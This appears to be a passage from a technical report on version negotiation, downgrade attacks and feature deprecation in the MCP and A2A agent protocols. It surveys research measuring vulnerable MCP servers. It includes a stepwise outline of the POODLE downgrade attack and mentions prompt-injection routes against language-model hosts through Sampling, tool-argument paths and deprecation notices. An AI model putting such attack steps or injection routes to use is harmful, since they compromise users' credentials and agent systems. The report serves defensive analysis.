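By then, TLS had a defence against tampering with the version. At the end of the opening exchange, each side checks a cryptographic summary of all the messages so far, so changing the version number makes the connection fail. Browsers got around this defence to cope with faulty servers. Some servers dropped the connection when a browser offered a version they didn't know, so browsers would connect again and offer an older one. POODLE took advantage of this:

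1. An attacker on the victim's network cuts the connection whenever the browser offers TLS.
2. The browser tries older versions until it reaches SSL 3.0, which the attacker lets through.
3. A script on a malicious website makes the browser send many requests to, for example, the victim's bank. Each one contains the victim's login cookie.
4. SSL 3.0 fills up the end of a message with padding, and the server does not check most of it. The attacker replaces the encrypted padding with a copy of an encrypted block that contains part of the cookie.
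5. The server accepts the altered message about once in 256 attempts, and each success reveals one byte of the cookie.

A 16-byte cookie would take about 16 × 256 = 4,096 requests. The final connection was valid SSL 3.0, and nobody had changed the version in it. The deception happened in the earlier, failed connections, which left no trace in the browser's last attempt. MCP's fallback has the same weakness, because an `initialize` request does not show whether the client tried a newer version first.

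The IETF's remedy, published in 2015 as RFC 7507, was a signalling value called `TLS_FALLBACK_SCSV`. A browser adds it to the opening message whenever it retries with an older version. If the server supports a newer version than the browser is offering, it treats the earlier failure as suspicious and refuses the connection. An old server ignores the value and connects as before. The attacker cannot remove the value, because the cryptographic summary covers it. However, the remedy works only when both the browser and the server have been updated.

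TLS 1.3, published in 2018, added a way for servers to warn clients of a downgrade. Each server sends a random number during the opening exchange. If a server that supports TLS 1.3 agrees to an older version, it must end that number with eight fixed bytes, seven of which spell "DOWNGRD". A client that supports TLS 1.3 must check for these bytes and disconnect if they are present. In most of the older key exchange methods, the server signs the random number, so an attacker cannot alter it. One older method, based on RSA encryption, has less protection because it lacks this signature.

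MCP could copy the signalling value by adding a field to `initialize` that means "this client also supports 2026-07-28". A dual-era server that saw the field would refuse the handshake. The SDKs could also treat a request for 2026-07-28 through `initialize` as a warning that a modern attempt had failed. Currently, according to Model Context Protocol's *Protocol Versions* page for the Ruby SDK, that SDK responds to such a request by offering the latest handshake revision instead, and the TypeScript and Python SDKs do the same.

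Another agent protocol, from Microsoft, avoids the problem differently. The client lists the versions it supports and the host picks one, usually the newest, so the host can see the best available version before choosing.

A new field in MCP would catch the faulty firewall but not the hostile gateway, which could delete the field. Stopping the gateway would require a signature that the server could check when the message arrived, and MCP's negotiation rules do not include one.

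### What each protocol has and lacks

| Protection | MCP 2026-07-28 | A2A 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated negotiation | Only what HTTPS provides | HTTPS or TLS is mandatory in production, and agents may sign their cards |
| Signal that a client has fallen back | None | None |
| Minimum version | Optional settings in the TypeScript SDK | Clients can insist on a version, and the Python SDK's servers refuse 0.3 by default |
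| Memory of a peer's earlier version | Recommended, but a client may still go back to an older era | Clients may cache cards, but no rule forbids accepting an older one |

The simplest defence against downgrades is to require a minimum version. In the TypeScript SDK, a client's developer can "pin" 2026-07-28, which makes the connection fail rather than fall back to the old revision. A server's developer can set `legacy: 'reject'` to refuse the old revision. Both settings work even against a hostile gateway, because a client or server configured this way will not use the old revision whatever it receives.

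A minimum-version rule has to accept newer versions too. MuleSoft's *Agent Network Best Practices* includes a rule that accepts only agent cards from the 0.3 family, partly because older versions may lack security improvements. That reason is sound, but the rule also rejects an agent that has moved entirely to 1.0.

Remembering which servers are modern helps clients that cannot set a minimum version because they connect to servers of all ages. MCP's current advice on this is mainly meant to save time. If a request to a server remembered as modern later fails, the client can test the server again and fall back to an older version. A safer client would treat a server's move to an older version as an error and ask the user before continuing. This can't protect the first connection, and it will occasionally raise a false alarm when an operator has gone back to an old version after a failed update.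 For a server that handles payments, that seems a minor drawback.

*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani et al., 2026) assesses 12 risks in four agent protocols, including missing rollback protection. It rates MCP as high risk in the update stage, partly because MCP lacks this protection, and criticises A2A's backward compatibility. The ratings are judgements based on the protocols' designs, not the results of attacks. The MCP entry is mostly about operators reinstalling old server software, which better version negotiation would not prevent.

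Extensions need the same care. Suppose A2A fixed multi-hop identity loss with an extension, as Lotfi and colleagues suggested. If a client does not request an extension, or requests a version the agent lacks, an A2A agent normally continues without it. The agent would then silently drop the protection unless it had marked the extension as required. In MCP, if only one party supports an extension, that party must either fall back to the core protocol or reject the request. Rejecting the request is safer for a security extension.

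### Refusing old software or keeping it running

Each old revision that a server supports adds code to maintain and gives attackers more to try. At a maintainers' meeting in New York in March 2026, large implementers called indefinite support for past versions "corrosive tech debt", according to Model Context Protocol. The project has since set minimum periods before it can remove a feature, but each operator still decides when to stop accepting old clients.

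Refusing older versions too early would cut off people who have done nothing wrong. A public MCP server that rejected the handshake today would lock out every client that uses the TypeScript SDK's default setting, even recently updated ones. Some developers also have to wait for their tools. Ghumare points out that A2A's JavaScript SDK reached 1.0 on 22 July 2026, four months after the specification was final. An agent that dropped 0.3 in April would have turned away developers who had no finished 1.0 library to move to.

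Operators should decide whether to keep supporting an old revision based on the flaw. If the revision has no known weakness that affects the server, supporting it takes effort but adds little security risk. If attackers are exploiting a weakness that the operator cannot fix under the old rules, the operator should refuse old clients immediately, despite the disruption. In cases between these two, operators can use the version stated in each request to count how many clients a cutoff would affect and contact the largest users first.

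A server can also refuse only some requests from old clients. The TypeScript SDK passes the era of each request to the developer's code before that code sets up the tools. The invoice server could therefore let old clients read invoices but offer `delete_invoice` only to modern ones. An attacker who forced a downgrade would lose access to the most dangerous tool. The developer has to both hide the tool from old clients and reject their calls to it, because an old client may have saved its name.

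Clients that the server rejects need a useful error message. A legacy MCP client cannot switch to a newer protocol revision by itself, and its user may see only the error text. Model Context Protocol recommends that modern servers list the revisions they support in that error, so that the user at least knows the client needs an update.

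## Deprecating and removing an unsafe feature

An operator who refuses an old revision protects only one server. The feature that made the revision unsafe may still be in the current specification, where developers of new software will implement it. Only the protocol's maintainers can remove it, and removing it breaks programs that still need it. They usually deprecate the feature first, leaving it in the specification while discouraging its use and scheduling its removal.

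### Before MCP had a policy

Until 2026, MCP had no general rules for retiring features and did so inconsistently. JSON-RPC batching, which lets a program put several requests in one message, entered the protocol in the revision of 26 March 2025. The next revision removed it 84 days later, on 18 June, with no deprecation period.

HTTP+SSE was MCP's original transport for reaching remote servers. It uses Server-Sent Events, a web technology in which the server keeps a connection open to send messages to the client. The March 2025 revision deprecated HTTP+SSE in favor of Streamable HTTP but set no removal date. When developers asked for one in a public discussion, the maintainers had no policy to cite.

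Some operators set their own deprecation dates. The data company Keboola announced in *SSE Transport Deprecation* that it would deprecate the SSE transport on its MCP server from 1 April 2026, because the transport tied each client to one copy of the server. Keeping an old transport in use is also a security risk, as shown by the Google MCP Toolbox flaw that affected only MCP's 2024 transport.

The specification also called two values of a setting named `includeContext` "soft-deprecated". Implementers could not tell whether this differed from "deprecated", or how long either state would last.

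### How SEP-2596 retires a feature

The present rules come from SEP-2596, which Delimarsky (2026), in *Specification Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy*, proposed in April. MCP adopted them with the July 2026 revision. They cover the core protocol's messages, capabilities, transports, data types and required behaviour, but not the functions of individual SDKs. Every feature is in one of three states:

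| State | Meaning | What implementers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Active | The feature is in the current revision, with no planned removal | Follow its requirements |
| Deprecated | The feature is still in the specification but scheduled for removal | Not adopt it in new software, and move existing software off it before the earliest removal date |
| Removed | The maintainers have deleted it from the draft of the next revision | Not depend on it in software written for that revision |

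An SEP that deprecates a feature must give at least one of three grounds: another feature covers the same uses, the feature poses a security, privacy or interoperability risk that can't be mitigated in place, or too few people use it to justify maintaining it. The Model Context Protocol's policy page adds a fourth, any other reason the core maintainers consider appropriate, so the list is closer to guidance than to a limit.

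The SEP must also document a migration path or state that none is needed. If it names a replacement, that replacement must be active when the deprecation takes effect, though both can arrive in the same revision. This stops the maintainers from sending developers to a feature that doesn't exist yet. It could also delay the deprecation of an unsafe feature while its replacement is still a draft, unless the maintainers are willing to tell people to stop using the feature without offering a replacement.

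Once the core maintainers approve the SEP, they add a notice to the specification's text, a tag to its data definitions, an entry in the revision's changelog and a row in a public registry. The registry, Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features*, lists each feature's migration path and the earliest it can be removed.

The core maintainers decide on removal while preparing a release. A feature isn't removed automatically when the minimum period ends, and it can stay deprecated for years. Removal doesn't need a second SEP, because the community has already debated the decision, but the core maintainers must check that the named replacement is still active. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecation policy*, a page for the PHP SDK, incorrectly says that removal requires its own proposal. Developers who rely on that page could expect a public proposal to warn them before a removal, but none will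 be published.

If circumstances change, another SEP can restore a deprecated feature to active. A later deprecation would then start a new minimum period.

### What the SDKs must do

Most developers learn about MCP through an SDK, so the policy sets requirements for SDKs in Tier 1, the project's grade for fully supported libraries. In its next release after a deprecation takes effect, a Tier 1 SDK must mark the affected functions as deprecated using whatever mechanism its programming language provides. Code editors usually show these marks, often by striking through the function's name. The SDK should also print a warning when a program uses the feature. According to Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers*, the SDK Working Group may demote a library that consistently fails to do this. These requirements don't apply to libraries in lower tiers.

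The Python SDK's maintainers go further than the policy requires by putting the warnings in a category that Python shows by default, unlike ordinary deprecation warnings. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features*, the SDK's guide, also explains how to make a project's automated tests fail on the warning with one line of configuration.

The SDK uses the same warning to retire its own unsafe defaults. If a developer sets a server's address but doesn't configure token audience checking, the SDK currently leaves the check off. Version 3.0 will turn it on in that case and require the issuer setting from the September fix. SEP-2596 does not govern such changes, so an SDK's maintainers can make them without waiting for a new revision.

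### Working out the dates

A deprecated feature must stay in the specification for at least twelve months. The period begins when the maintainers release the revision that first marks the feature as deprecated, not when they approve the SEP. They can remove the feature in any revision released on or after the end of that period. Delimarsky chose twelve months to cover two six-month release cycles, one for SDK maintainers to support the change and one for other developers to adopt it.

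A feature first deprecated in the revision of 28 July 2026 can be removed no earlier than the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027. In November 2026, the Model Context Protocol project announced that revisions would normally come out on the last Tuesday of March and September. The next two are due on 30 March and 28 September 2027, so the feature should remain until at least September.

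The core maintainers can shorten the twelve months between deprecation and removal if a feature poses an active security risk, but they must allow at least 90 days. For a feature deprecated on 28 July 2026, that minimum ended on 26 October 2026. No revision came out then, so the feature could not be removed until 30 March 2027, 245 days after its deprecation.

| Deprecated on | Route | Minimum period ends | First scheduled revision that could omit the feature |
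|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July 2026 | Ordinary | 28 July 2027 | 28 September 2027 |
| 28 July 2026 | Expedited | 26 October 2026 | 30 March 2027 |
| 30 March 2027 | Ordinary | 30 March 2028 | 26 September 2028 |
| 30 March 2027 | Expedited | 28 June 2027 | 28 September 2027 |

If somebody published a serious flaw in a currently active feature in December 2026, the deprecation could not take effect until the March 2027 revision. The feature could not be removed until September, more than nine months after the flaw became public.

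Under the ordinary route, the feature would have to wait for the September revision, because the last Tuesday of March 2028 is the 28th, two days before the twelve months end. This will happen often, since releases a year apart are usually 52 weeks, or 364 days, apart. The maintainers probably didn't intend an eighteen-month minimum. They could avoid it by moving a release by a few days or by counting two releases instead of twelve months.

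The release calendar also requires accepted proposals to be complete two and a half months before a release, which means mid-January for the March revision. In the final month, the core maintainers can still admit a critical security fix by a full vote. An unscheduled revision would shorten all these waits but give SDK teams less time to prepare.

### When maintainers can use the shorter route

Expedited removal requires a vulnerability that cannot be mitigated in place and that has either a published security advisory or documented exploitation by attackers. The core maintainers must approve the shorter period and record their decision in an SEP.

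A flaw under embargo normally does not meet the first condition, because nobody has published an advisory. It could qualify if attackers were already exploiting it and someone had documented the attacks, but an embargo should end at that point anyway. The maintainers can still prepare the SEP privately and publish it with the advisory. This may save little time, because the 90 days do not start until the next revision.

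A disputed flaw is harder to classify because the policy doesn't say who must publish the advisory. OX Security published one about MCP's stdio transport, and CISA listed LiteLLM's related flaw as exploited, so a literal reader could argue that stdio meets the first condition. It would almost certainly fail the second, because applications can stop strangers from choosing the command, and LiteLLM released a fix without any change to MCP.

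The core maintainers decide both whether a behaviour is a vulnerability and whether to shorten the deprecation period. They would also have to approve any SEP from someone who disagreed. A maintainer who considers a behaviour intentional can still support deprecating it for other reasons over the ordinary twelve months.

People could disagree about what counts as an "in-place mitigation" even when they agree that a flaw is real. Many MCP features are optional, and if switching one off counts as mitigation, hardly any of them could qualify for expedited removal. The CVE rules are similarly unclear about whether giving up a feature counts as using a protocol securely. The policy would be clearer if it counted only mitigations that let people keep using the feature.

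Expedited removal, even when available, protects users slowly. By contrast, maintainers of Tier 1 SDKs are expected to resolve a vulnerability with a CVSS score of 7.0 or more within seven days, and they can do so by disabling the dangerous function. Removal also leaves older revisions of the specification available. According to Model Context Protocol's *Versioning*, the maintainers do not change past revisions, so two programs that agree to use a revision containing the feature can still use it. Removal mainly stops new software from adopting the feature and lets SDK maintainers eventually delete the code.

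### Roots, Sampling and Logging

The first deprecations under the policy included three of MCP's original features. Roots let a client tell a server which folders to work in. Sampling let a server request text from the client's language model. Logging let a server send log messages to the client.

Roots, Sampling and Logging were retired because they had the weakest adoption relative to their complexity, according to SEP-2577, not for security reasons. The proposal lists existing alternatives for each. Few clients support Roots, and servers do not have to stay within the folders they receive. Sampling is difficult to build because the client needs a way for the user to approve requests, rules for choosing a model and protection against misuse. Mature logging tools already do what Logging does.

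The proposal does discuss security, but as a benefit of the change. Model Context Protocol calls Sampling the most sensitive of the three features, because a server can use it for prompt injection or to extract private data. Roots reveals some information about the user's files, which might help a malicious server look for others. Logging carries little risk of its own.

The replacements have risks too. SEP-2577 advises servers that need a language model to call a provider directly. With Sampling, the host could show the user a server's request to the model and refuse to forward it. If the server contacts a provider itself, the host may never see the request or which company received the data. If folders are passed as tool arguments instead of through Roots, the model may write the path, so hidden instructions in a web page could influence the path. Fixed server configuration, another suggested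 replacement, avoids this problem.

The three features are supposed to keep working throughout the deprecation period, but some existing code already fails under the July 2026 revision. Sampling and the main Roots function both relied on a server sending a request to a client, and the revision removed the channel for such requests. A server must now return a partial answer containing its request, and the client retries the original call with the requested information added. Both still work this way, but a Python server that calls the old Sampling function over a July 2026 connection gets a deprecation warning and then an error.

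Without any deprecation period, the revision also removed the opening handshake, sessions and `ping`, a message that checks whether the other side is still there. When announcing the release candidate, Model Context Protocol (2026) said the same release would introduce a policy to let MCP develop without breaking existing software. Model Context Protocol lists the three removals in the revision's changelog, but the registry records no removals under that policy so far. Programs can still use all three features by agreeing on an older revision.

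The registry contains some other irregularities:

- Dynamic client registration became deprecated through an ordinary pull request, although the policy requires an SEP.
- For HTTP+SSE, the registry gives the earliest removal as three months after SEP-2596 became final, and leaves readers to find that date. The SEP was final by the July release, so the period ended by 28 October 2026 at the latest. The March 2027 revision could therefore remove the transport.
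- SEP-2596 justified the short period for HTTP+SSE and the `includeContext` values by stating that both had been deprecated for well over a year. The registry dates the `includeContext` deprecation to November 2025, less than five months before the proposal. This mistake has no practical effect, because those values will stay until Sampling goes.

The three main features were relatively easy to retire because few people used them. A popular unsafe feature would be much harder to retire. Model Context Protocol's roadmap, updated in November 2026, proposes using HTTP in place of the message format that local servers use over stdio. The client would still start the server as a local program, so the change would not address OX Security's complaint.

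### A2A counts major versions

When A2A's maintainers rename a message or field, they mark the old name as deprecated and SHOULD NOT remove it before the first major version after the replacement appears. A2A also requires a migration guide for major breaking changes and recommends that SDKs keep accepting the old names as aliases.

This helps developers who want to know which upgrade might break their software, but it doesn't tell them when that upgrade will arrive. If A2A replaced a field in version 1.1, the old name would normally last until 2.0, which could arrive in six months or five years. MCP's registry at least lists the earliest date a feature could be removed.

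A2A's rule has no exception for security. The maintainers could still remove a dangerous field early, because SHOULD NOT allows departures for good reason, but the rule sets no minimum notice period or conditions for doing so. The rule is also mainly about names, and it doesn't cover how to retire a behaviour, such as letting one client join another client's context, when the field names stay the same. A2A's committee would have to decide case by case how much notice to give developers of such a change.

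### How SSL 3.0 and early TLS ended

The encryption protocols behind HTTPS show how long formal retirement can take. The IETF prohibited SSL 3.0 in June 2015 (RFC 7568) and TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in March 2021 (RFC 8996). Researchers had known of relevant weaknesses for well over a decade.

| Version | Replacement available | Early warning | IETF prohibition | Years from warning to prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
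| SSL 3.0 (1996) | TLS 1.0, 1999 | Predictable starting values for encryption, 2002 | 2015 | 13 |
| TLS 1.0 (1999) | TLS 1.1, 2006 | The same weakness, 2002 | 2021 | 19 |
| TLS 1.1 (2006) | TLS 1.2, 2008 | Attacks on the SHA-1 hash function, 2005 | 2021 | 16 |

The early warnings concerned attacks that seemed impractical. In September 2011, Thai Duong and Juliano Rizzo demonstrated a practical attack on TLS 1.0, called BEAST, which used the predictable starting values to recover a website's login cookies. Browser developers blocked it by changing how they divided data into encrypted records, and TLS 1.0 stayed in use for years.

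The POODLE vulnerability, disclosed in October 2014, was harder to fix because the weakness was in SSL 3.0's own padding rules. Mozilla disabled SSL 3.0 in Firefox within seven weeks of the disclosure, Google disabled it in Chrome after about three months, and the IETF prohibited its use after eight months.

MCP's conditions for expedited removal would probably have separated these cases in the same way. SSL 3.0 would have qualified after POODLE because researchers had published the attack and users had no good way to keep using the protocol safely. TLS 1.0 would not have qualified after BEAST because browsers had a workaround. Ruling out expedited removal when a workaround exists avoids unnecessary disruption, but it also lets a weak design stay in use as long as people keep finding workarounds.

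The payment card industry set a deadline for dropping TLS 1.0 before the IETF deprecated it. In April 2015, the PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for businesses that handle card payments, gave those businesses until June 2016 to stop relying on SSL and early versions of TLS. Many could not meet the date, and the council postponed it to 30 June 2018, which was still more than two and a half years before RFC 8996. It also made an exception for payment terminals that known attacks could not affect.

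Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla announced together in October 2018 that their browsers would drop TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in the first half of 2020. Mozilla disabled them in March 2020 but soon turned them back on because some government websites with pandemic information still needed them. It disabled them again that June.

The major browsers had stopped using the old versions by default before the IETF prohibited them. The formal documents still gave security teams and auditors a clear rule to cite, and they updated dozens of other standards that referred to the old versions. But website operators had a stronger reason to upgrade when their customers' browsers would not connect. For MCP, the developers of the most popular host applications could apply similar pressure by refusing to support an unsafe feature before the specification removes it.

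### What the policy leaves open

SEP-2596 doesn't settle how long SDKs must support old revisions, although its warnings depend on this. Suppose a developer installs an SDK in June 2026, before Sampling is deprecated, and next updates it in October 2027, after a revision has removed Sampling. If the new SDK supports only the latest revision, the developer loses the function without ever seeing a warning.

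Delimarsky suggests requiring Tier 1 SDKs to support every revision that was current within at least the previous twelve months. Model Context Protocol lists this as work to pursue alongside the policy, but the tier requirements published by November 2026 set no such period. They require Tier 1 SDKs to implement all non-experimental features, such as Sampling. Maintainers who dropped Sampling early to protect users could therefore put their SDK's Tier 1 status at risk.

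Supporting old revisions for longer gives developers more notice before a feature is removed, but it also keeps unsafe features available. For instance, Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28* explains that the TypeScript SDK's automatic mode can still fall back to the 2025 revisions. SDKs could reduce this risk by keeping old code for a year but turning it off by default. This would give developers who need the old code time to migrate while reducing the ways attackers could target everyone else.

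Developers who write their own implementation don't get warnings from an SDK. The policy suggests adding a deprecation notice to the protocol's messages, similar to the warning header that Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, sends with its responses. When a client used a deprecated feature, the server would include the notice in its response, and the client could log it. The notice would only help if somebody read the logs, and existing clients would probably ignore a field they didn't recognise. If the host passed the notice to a language model, a malicious server could also use it to insert instructions, so a short code from a fixed list would be safer than free text.

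The maintainers also lack shared data on which features people use, so a claim that hardly anyone uses a feature depends on what the SDK maintainers say, and they may know little about private servers inside companies. This matters most for an old feature with a security flaw, because the maintainers need to know how many users an early removal would cut off.

The twelve-month minimum applies to a month-old feature as well as one that everybody has used for years. Kubernetes sets shorter periods for experimental features. With a similar rule, MCP could have corrected its mistake over JSON-RPC batching quickly, and developers would have known from the start that the feature might not last. Without such a rule, the maintainers' best protection is to test risky ideas as optional extensions, which SEP-2596 does not cover, before adding them to the core protocol.

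## Checking that deployed systems have the fix

Maintainers can publish a fix and schedule the unsafe feature for removal without knowing how many people are still exposed. Anbiaee and colleagues point out that no authority makes MCP's users install secure versions, so attackers can keep exploiting a flaw after its disclosure. Finding out how long the danger lasts requires checking the software people are running.

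### Why a published fix says little about exposure

Many projects pin their dependencies, which means they install the same version of each library until a developer changes it. Pinning protects a program from updates that would break it, but it also keeps out security fixes. *On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven* (2025), a study of a Java package system, cites earlier research in which more than 80% of about 4,600 GitHub projects had outdated dependencies. Developers put off updates because they fear their code will stop working, and sometimes it does. For example, the TypeScript SDK's fix for mixed-up answers stops vulnerable servers until someone rewrites them.

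A project can instead accept the newest version of each dependency, so that fixes arrive automatically. But a malicious release would arrive the same way. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026), a study of MCP's public registry, counts unpinned dependencies as a weakness.

Updating a library does not change code that a developer has copied from it. Anyone who pasted in the old official examples that shared one server between clients still has that code, and a scanner that reads only the list of dependencies will not find it.

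Some software has no official SDK to update. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 open-source host applications from GitHub, using a language model to classify them and checking samples by hand. Of the 1,710 whose method of communication it could establish, 18.9% used their own client code instead of an official SDK. It also found no standard name for the file in which a host lists its servers. The most common, `mcp.json`, appeared in only 30.7% of the applications that used such files, so a company may struggle even to list the servers its software depends on.

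Outsiders cannot scan stdio servers or servers inside a company's network. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), a survey of MCP servers on the public internet, notes that local servers may be the majority.

### Measures a maintainer could track

No single number describes how far a fix has spread, but several partial measures are possible.

| Measure | Calculation | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
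| Share of reachable servers on a fixed revision | Servers that offer a fixed revision, divided by all servers a scan can reach | Private and stdio servers, and whether a server still accepts the flawed revision too |
| Share of requests on a fixed revision | Requests that name a fixed revision, divided by all requests to a service | Small users, whom a few busy clients can outweigh |
| Share of downloads with the fix | Downloads of fixed SDK versions, divided by all downloads of that SDK | Copies already installed, copied code and software with no official SDK |
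| Share of servers that pass a test for the flaw | Servers that resist a harmless version of the attack, divided by all servers tested | Servers the tester cannot reach or log in to, and every other flaw |
| Median time to upgrade | Days from the fix until half of the affected deployments have it | The slower half, which may take years |

The first two measures work only for flaws in the specification, because a revision's label does not show which SDK version a server uses. Download figures cannot show whether a developer turned on a setting that the fix requires, such as the TypeScript SDK's token check.

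The median time to upgrade can be too low if it is calculated only from servers that have upgraded. Suppose 100 servers have a flaw when the fix is released, and 60 days later 40 of them have upgraded, most of those within ten days. The median for those 40 is ten days or less, but most of the 100 servers have not upgraded, so the median for the whole group is still unknown and must be more than 60 days.

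A share can also change without anyone upgrading. Padilla scanned for MCP servers four times in July 2026. Between the scans of 21 and 24 July, 193 of 464 servers (41.6%) disappeared. The number that Padilla rated critical fell from 41 to 35, but the total fell faster, so critical servers rose from 8.8% to 11.8% of the total. A server that disappears may return at a new address with the same flaw. To measure upgrades, a maintainer has to follow the same servers over time and count the missing ones separately.

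### What researchers have measured

The best available evidence on slow upgrades concerns HTTP+SSE, the transport that MCP deprecated in March 2025. In August 2026, Kraishan found 308 servers that still listed the SSE transport, about 2% of the 14,353 registered servers with available source code. The registry's records begin in September 2025, so developers published all these listings after the deprecation.

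Kraishan's scanner flagged at least one serious weakness in 44.2% of the SSE servers, compared with 12.3% of those listing Streamable HTTP. Both percentages are probably too high, because the scanner looks for suspicious patterns in code, and a manual check of 294 findings confirmed only 56% of them. The gap is still wide enough to suggest that servers using an old transport tend to have neglected code.

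Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, sent an MCP handshake to 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines for internet-connected machines. They confirmed 7,973 live servers, 40.55% of which let anyone use their tools without logging in. In a smaller test, they found client registration flaws in nearly every server examined. Padilla's equivalent figure seems much worse, with 91.8% of 414 tested servers lacking OAuth.

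Much of the difference comes from the definitions and the samples. Padilla's figure includes servers that use an API key or another fixed credential. Including them would make the figure from Zhou and colleagues 69.5%. Padilla also excluded servers that answered the first scan with a login error, so the sample leans towards open servers. Neither study measures missing patches, since MCP lets operators decide whether to require a login. But researchers could track a particular fix by repeating such a scan with a test for the flaw it corrects.

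*ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) reports 253 vulnerabilities in 118 MCP servers. Its testing system, also called ToFu, compares a tool's behavior with its description. For example, if a tool is supposed to read files only within a workspace folder, ToFu sends it a path such as `../../etc/passwd` and checks whether it opens a file outside that folder. A language model helps select from 74 security checks and writes the first test inputs. Ordinary code then varies the inputs and applies the checks.

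Ananto and colleagues started with 13,875 records of MCP projects. They kept Python and JavaScript projects on GitHub with at least ten stars, and ended up with 273 servers they could run. ToFu reported 508 possible bugs. The researchers rejected 103 after manual review and removed 152 duplicates, which left 253 in 118 servers, or 43% of those tested.

| Type of bug | Number |
|---|---|
| Tool returns an attacker's text without making it safe | 115 |
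| Tool reaches files outside the permitted folder | 64 |
| Attacker can forge entries in a log | 58 |
| Server sends requests to addresses it should refuse | 7 |
| Tool leaks data | 5 |
| Attacker can run system commands | 3 |
| Tool leaves a temporary file behind | 1 |

About two-thirds of the bugs involve unsafe output or forged log entries, which are usually less serious than letting an attacker run commands. All 253 are implementation flaws in particular servers, so a new revision of MCP would not fix them. Because the study tested one saved copy of each project, it cannot show which versions people run or how quickly they install fixes.

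Even published vulnerabilities are hard to count. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) searched the US National Vulnerability Database for "MCP" in February 2026 and found 116 CVE records, only 35 of which directly concerned open-source MCP servers. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), which analyses a dataset of such flaws, warns that conclusions about the whole ecosystem will need more data over a longer period.

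None of these studies reports how many deployments use each MCP revision, how far their SDKs lag behind the latest version, or how long a typical upgrade takes. None covers A2A deployments. Their closest evidence on upgrade times is Padilla's early impression, from reporting 68 vulnerabilities, that some developers released a patch within 24 hours, others did not reply for weeks, and some had abandoned projects that were still running.

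MCP's maintainers could fill part of this gap with little effort by publishing SDK download counts for each version. The companies behind large hosts could also publish the share of their connections that use each revision.

### Turning a requirement into a test

A conformance test checks whether software does what its specification requires. An operator can use one to check a fix directly, whatever version number the software reports. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, derive such tests from the text of a specification. The method resembles that of AgentThread, the researchers' later system for analysing five protocols. MCP's rule that servers must sanitise tool outputs becomes a test as follows:

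1. The researchers extract the rule from the official documents, along with every other clause that affects security. For MCP, they found 37 clauses in eight documents.
2. They record each clause in a fixed format that states what triggers an action and what it changes. They keep the protocol's normal steps separate from accidents, such as an expired credential, and from an attacker's actions.
3. They translate the records into TLA+, along with security rules that must always hold. The rule for this clause is that text from outside, such as a tool's output, can never change the model's system instructions.
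4. A model checker looks for a sequence of steps that breaks the rule.
5. An adapter turns each step into a real message, such as `tools/call`, and sends it to an SDK or server. The test then checks whether the real software breaks the rule too.

Zheng and Zhang checked five protocols against 11 security principles and found violations in 33 of the 55 combinations. They ran 42 tests on the Python SDKs of two protocols and on official reference servers. The tests confirmed some violations in real software, but they did not report how many tests failed, because disclosure was still under way. In models that combined protocols or chained servers, 20 of 21 security properties failed.

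Adding these numbers to the 35 findings in *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* would probably count many findings twice. That later study, by Zheng, Zhang and others, also applied 11 checks to five protocols.

The final test is the most useful output for a maintainer. The SDK team can run it on every release, and operators can run it on their own servers after an update. Testing for simple flaws does not require the earlier steps. For example, the Host header test for DNS rebinding takes a single request.

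A server can pass these tests and still be unsafe. Zheng and Zhang's models contain only two or three agents and two capabilities, so they could miss an attack that needs a longer chain. The researchers may also misinterpret the specification's prose. If the specification lacks a rule, flawed software can pass every conformance test. A2A context injection could go undetected for this reason, because the specification does not clearly require agents to check who owns a context.

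The test itself can be wrong, like the older conformance test that made the TypeScript SDK accept a risky type of header parameter.

An SDK's result is also weak evidence about the code that developers add to it, where Ananto and colleagues found their bugs. Even a test of the finished server can miss a flaw by chance. When they ran ToFu three times on the same servers, each run reported about 430 possible bugs, but only 342 appeared in all three. An operator checking a repair should therefore rerun the exact input that triggered the bug instead of relying on a new random search.

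### Why secure internet protocols spread slowly

Measurement can show that people have not upgraded, but it does not give them a reason to upgrade. Bucknall and colleagues compare agent protocols with four improvements to the internet that took many years to spread, even though the technology worked.

| Protocol | What it adds | Adoption | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | Encryption for websites | Standardised in 2000, but half of the most popular websites still used plain HTTP by default in 2017 | The cost of certificates and difficult setup |
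| IPv6 | A successor to the internet's original addressing system | Standardised in 1998, and now serves about 50% of users | Incompatibility with the older version, IPv4 |
| DNSSEC | Proof that the directory of website names has given a genuine answer | Introduced in 2005, with adoption still below 10% | Little benefit until others adopt it |
| RPKI | Protection against false claims about where to send internet traffic | Reached 50% coverage only recently | Coordination between organisations |

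HTTPS spread after three changes. Let's Encrypt made certificates free and easy to install, browsers began to warn users about unencrypted websites, and the US government required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016. These changes overlapped, so their effects are hard to separate.

An MCP server that starts checking token audiences protects its own users straight away, just as a website that adopts HTTPS protects its visitors. A repair for multi-hop identity loss in A2A would be more like DNSSEC, because it would be of little use until every agent in a chain supported it. IPv6 shows how much incompatibility can slow an upgrade, although it was not mainly a security measure.

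MCP may do better than these examples because its SDKs are easier to replace than network equipment and a few popular hosts can update many users at once. Bucknall and colleagues argue that the conditions for a security deficit exist in MCP, but they acknowledge that they have not shown it already has one.

### Free tools, warnings and mandates

Bucknall and colleagues suggest an equivalent for each of the three changes that helped HTTPS. Maintainers or other organisations could offer free, automatic scanning and certification of MCP servers. The official SDKs could warn users when an agent connects to an uncertified server. Large companies and government agencies could require certification for critical servers.

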